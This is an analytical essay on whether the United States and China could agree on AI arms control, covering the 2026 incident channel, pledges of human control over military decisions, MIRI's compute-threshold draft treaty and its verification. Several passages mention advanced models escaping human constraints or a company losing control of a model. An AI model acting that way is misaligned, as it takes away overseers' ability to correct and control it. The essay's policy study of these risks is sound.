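Chinese officials have been more willing to describe AI itself as the danger. Xi Jinping said during his visit to Washington in September that the technology must develop under human control. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment,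 an American research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The essay is good evidence that the party lets people make this argument at a high level, but weaker evidence that Xi would accept limits. China is behind in the race, which gives it a reason to stress the dangers of racing whether or not it believes in them. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, when it called for abolishing nuclear weapons while building its own.

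However, Finke cites an estimate that American models are only around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap may be larger. A narrow gap would make a limit easier to agree on if Washington concluded that it could not win by much, but not if Beijing concluded that it could still catch up.

### What they have put in writing

In May 2026 the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that such talks give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason for the United States to take part, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

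The first meeting took place in September, during negotiations over tariffs and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Tying AI to trade could help, because one side could offer concessions on tariffs in exchange for concessions on AI. But a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the talks on AI.

The firmest commitment came at the end of Xi's visit, on 25 and 26 September, when the White House and the Chinese State Council each announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts, which are almost identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree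 to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The texts commit the two countries to talking, but not to any rules. They do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. If an American company briefly lost control of a model and nobody outside noticed, Washington would have to decide for itself whether to call Beijing. The 1963 hotline avoided this problem because each government already knew what it would use the line for.

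The next round was due in November. On the 11th, Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

### What leaders only said

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reuters reported that Trump said afterwards they had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing, but he gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control", which is compatible with almost any policy.

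The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

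Bessent also described the understanding in two ways in the same interview. His first version covered any military decision, but his second was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, a general could order an attack and leave AI to choose every target. The human could also be an officer with ten seconds to approve a recommendation. The two governments would have to settle such questions before it was clear what they had agreed.

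The promise about nuclear weapons is better documented. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. The statement shows that a Chinese leader can accept the principle, although it was not a treaty.

The written declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen shows how little such statements can mean. It repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Reagan and Gorbachev first adopted in 1985. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the leaders of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022, 52 days before Russia invaded Ukraine. A missile treaty followed two years after the 1985 statement, but none followed the 2022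 one. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the Shenzhen declaration.

The two smaller agreements therefore have a visible way out, since both governments have accepted the general idea and have somewhere to discuss it. Neither the September texts nor the accounts of Shenzhen mention limits on the most capable systems. American policy was also becoming more competitive. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

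Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They still had to settle import duty cuts and a tariff truce, according to AsiaOne.

### What inspectors could count

A promise about human control would be almost impossible to verify. The difference between AI that recommends a strike and AI that orders one may be a few lines of software, and no government will let a rival read the software that controls its nuclear forces. But the promise may not need much checking, because a government has little to gain by secretly handing over the decision to launch. The Outer Space Treaty needed little checking for much the same reason. The temptation to hand over decisions is greater with drones and air defences, where a human can be too slow.

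A channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other also needs no inspectors, though the country reporting an incident decides what to reveal. Compliance with shared safety rules would be partly visible, because each country could test the models that the other's companies release, but not the ones they keep for themselves.

Limits on development would depend on computer chips. Companies train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a great deal of electricity and come from a few manufacturers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, built its draft treaty around this fact. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations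 it uses:

| Operations in a training run | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Unrestricted |

Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Inspectors at monitored sites would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones.

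The difficulty of monitoring a limit depends on where governments set it. An H100 running at half its top speed performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives these approximate figures:

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 130 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,300 |
| 10²⁶ | 13,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 130,000 |

Satellites and electricity records could probably reveal a secret site with 130,000 chips. A site with 130 chips would cost about $4 million and could fit in an ordinary office building. The draft's limit of 10²⁴ is therefore much harder to monitor than a limit a thousand times higher, which would stop only the largest runs. The rule on small clusters helps, since 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. But they could reach 10²², the level that requires approval, in about a week.

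### What inspectors could not count

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow. At that rate, a developer could legally train an equally capable model after about fifteen months.

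The smallest cluster that inspectors need to find would shrink just as fast. If 16 chips is the right threshold now, the equivalent would be about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to watch individual chips, and eventually home computers.

MIRI therefore wants to ban some research as well. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, and proposes to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Checking on researchers would be much harder than counting chips, because a researcher can work out a better training method with a small experiment, and a government that wanted to cheat could employ a few hundred people in secret.

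Inspectors would also struggle with models that already exist, because anyone with a copy can run it on chips that were never part of a large cluster. The draft restricts training but mostly does not restrict the use of existing models, on the assumption that governments would act before those models became dangerous. The draft is meant to halt development before AI can automate AI research. Some of the independent experts it cites give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for that automation, so governments may have little time.

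Methods for checking chips remotely are not ready. Engineers are working on tamper-resistant features that would report what a chip is doing, but the MIRI draft assumes that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. Data centres also hold company secrets, customers' data and perhaps military work, so the transparency-security trade-off would be severe. Finke mentions a more ambitious system, without assuming it will exist, in which the parties jointly hold the keys to one another's AI hardware and any of them could halt the others' development by withholding its key.

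American chip controls may make monitoring harder in the long run. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, advanced chips will no longer all come from a few companies that the United States and its allies can monitor.

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into their "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is widespread. This is true of algorithms and the use of existing models, but very large clusters of chips are easier to monitor, much as missile silos were easier to count than missiles in 1972. Monitoring could therefore support a limit on the largest training runs, but not yet a complete halt to AI progress.

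### Politics in Washington

A president can set up an incident channel or promise human control of nuclear weapons without a vote in Congress. A treaty on limits would need the votes of 67 senators, and the government would find it hard to comply without a law that lets it control AI companies.

Congress has not passed such a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

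| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

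The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what an international limit would require, because evaluators inside American companies could gather much of the evidence China would want. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

The Republicans lost control of Congress in November. Their loss could help AI regulation, but it would not necessarily help a deal with China that Trump negotiates. Charles Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called the Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment". A Democrat who favours strict rules for American companies may still be unwilling to give Trump a diplomatic success or to trust Xi.

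The companies have a lot to lose from limits. A company that has paid for large data centres needs better models to sell, and chipmakers need it to keep buying chips. Finke expects companies with a stake in advanced AI to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax a limit, regardless of what that condition was intended to achieve.

Some people in the industry might nevertheless welcome limits that applied to everyone, since a company that would not stop alone could still support a rule that also stopped its rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, and Elon Musk has suggested that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely.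 But statements like Amodei's have been common for years and have not slowed the spending.

### Politics in Beijing

Outsiders know much less about Chinese politics. The government can impose rules on companies without winning over an opposition party, and it already requires developers of public chatbots to register them and assess their security. In November 2026 the state planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. These domestic rules would make it easier for China to accept shared safety rules.

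They do not show how China would respond to limits that foreigners could check. Chinese generals and technology companies seldom publish whatever views they have. Finke also notes that most countries have little data on public support for limiting AI.

### A halt led by the two powers

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would run the agreement through a joint executive council and press other countries to join. They would enforce it with sanctions and, if those failed, with other means of disrupting a dangerous project. The halt could last for decades, until researchers learned how to make superhuman AI safe.

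MIRI acknowledges that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, exposing some secrets and hurting investors. It also concedes that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept these drawbacks. Its main argument is that governments do not tolerate a 10% chance of catastrophe in any other field. By the figures in the first table, a government should sign if it believes the chance is above 10% a year, but not if it believes the chance is 10% in total, spread over several decades.

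A more practical objection is that the draft would require governments to do the hardest things at once, which are to find every large cluster of chips, control research and trust each other for decades. MIRI replies that governments could build up to the full agreement in stages, as they usually have in arms control. It also argues that waiting makes monitoring harder, because chips spread and secret sites multiply. This is a strong reason to start tracking chips early, which governments could do before they agree on any limit.

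### How a limit would end

Governments are more likely to accept a limit if they know how to get out of it. Finke studied the exit terms of earlier agreements, including the naval, nuclear and biological weapons treaties, and found that they mostly provide for states that want to leave before a treaty has achieved its purpose. None of the agreements specifies conditions under which its purpose is fulfilled and the whole treaty ends.

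Finke compares several ways to end or relax a limit on training. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could decide when AI had become safe, but governments might disagree with the panel about the risks or how much risk to accept. Finke recommends combining the two. The limit would last for a fixed period, and a new organisation, founded at the start, would set the conditions for relaxing it afterwards. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

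The four-month notice period is based on an example in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so the parties would have time to respond before the data centre was ready. This is shorter than the notice periods in about 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. It also allows little time for diplomacy, and a party that had secretly prepared would have a head start when the notice expired.

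The larger objection is that Finke's proposal postpones the hardest question. The United States and China would have to agree on who runs the new organisation, knowing that it might one day decide who can race ahead. Fearon's model suggests the best reply, which is that a short first period should be easier to negotiate because governments have less to gain by holding out for better terms. But some governments may decline to renew the agreement when that period ends, as several major powers did with the five-year balloon ban of 1899.

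### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object that China would cheat on an AI agreement. Many Americans would raise the same objection in the Senate, and Chinese officials could say the same about the United States. The MIRI draft assumes that each country will suspect the other of hiding chips.

A deal can be possible even if a rival is willing to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, both states would cheat if they could get away with it, and the deal holds when monitoring removes the incentive to cheat. The United States signed the INF Treaty even though it knew that the Soviet Union was violating the ABM Treaty. How much China could gain by cheating before anyone noticed therefore matters more than whether it is willing to cheat.

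China may be able to get away with fairly little cheating on a limit on the largest training runs, since it would have to hide an enormous site. Under a ban on research, it could get away with a great deal. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is also strong if Chinese leaders would cheat whatever the chance of detection. In the earlier example of hedging and risking, a 90% chance of cheating made a deal worse than none, even with monitoring that caught 95% of violations. The objection is therefore much more convincing against MIRI's full draft than against an incident channel, where a country that breaks its promise gains little.

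### Whether AI is harder than earlier weapons

*The Tragedy of Productivity* rates AI as less favourable for coordination than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on most of eight dimensions. It also lists five features of problems in which sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off: there are many actors, each choice harms others, each actor does better by racing whatever the others do, all would gain if everyone held back, and enforcement is difficult. AI scores highest on an index of how strongly these features apply, above climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs.

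The paper calls the index heuristic, and its ranking depends on scores that the author assigned. A computer has checked the arithmetic but cannot check whether AI deserves a higher score than nuclear weapons. The comparison also uses cases in which arms control succeeded. The problems in those cases may look easier now than they did before negotiators solved them.

The best reply concerns the third feature, because whether racing is the better choice may depend on what a rival does. Suppose that a country values racing at 10 and would count an AI disaster as a loss of 100. If its rival holds back, racing adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. That is an expected loss of 15 for a gain of 10, so the country should hold back too. If the rival is already racing, joining in adds only 3 points, an expected loss of 3, so the country should race. Two countries in this position will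 each hold back if they are confident that the other will.

The paper recognises that some security problems have this structure, and that cooperation can last under certain conditions when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly. Whether AI is such a case depends on what leaders believe. If Trump thinks AI poses no threat to humanity, he has no reason to hold back even when Xi does. If both leaders came to believe the Qiushi essay's warning, good monitoring might be enough to stop the race.

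### The conditions for each agreement

The marks below are judgements about early December 2026. "Met" means the condition would probably not prevent an agreement, and "unknown" means there is too little public evidence to tell.

| Condition | Human control of nuclear and other major military decisions | Incident channel and shared safety rules | Limits on the most capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
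| **Inaction looks worse than a deal: United States** | Met: the promise costs little, and Bessent called it very important | Partly met: Washington agreed to the channel but not to shared rules | Unmet: Trump dismisses the danger, and officials want to keep the lead |
| **Inaction looks worse than a deal: China** | Met for nuclear weapons: Xi accepted the principle in 2024. Unknown for other decisions | Partly met: Beijing agreed to the channel and is planning safety standards at home | Unknown: Qiushi warned of a threat to human survival, but Beijing has not publicly offered limits |
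| **Way out: United States** | Partly met: a written statement on nuclear weapons in 2024, only remarks on other decisions in 2026 | Partly met: a written commitment to talk, but no agreed rules | Unmet: no known talks on limits, and tighter chip controls |
| **Way out: China** | Partly met: its account of Shenzhen supports human control only in general terms | Partly met: its September text matches the American one | Unknown: no public position on limits |
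| **Monitoring: United States** | Unmet: rivals cannot inspect its command software, though a nuclear promise needs little checking | Partly met: outsiders can test released models but not internal ones | Partly met: large chip clusters are visible, but research is not |
| **Monitoring: China** | Unmet: its command software is just as closed | Partly met: outsiders can test the models it publishes but not the rest | Partly met: large clusters are visible, but chips made in China will be harder to track |
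| **Politics at home: United States** | Met: the president needs no vote in Congress | Partly met: the channel needs no vote, but binding rules need laws that Congress has not passed | Unmet: no law to enforce limits, heavy investment by companies, and 67 votes needed for a treaty |
| **Politics at home: China** | Unknown: the military's views are not public | Partly met: the government already regulates AI companies | Unknown: little evidence of what generals, officials or companies would accept |
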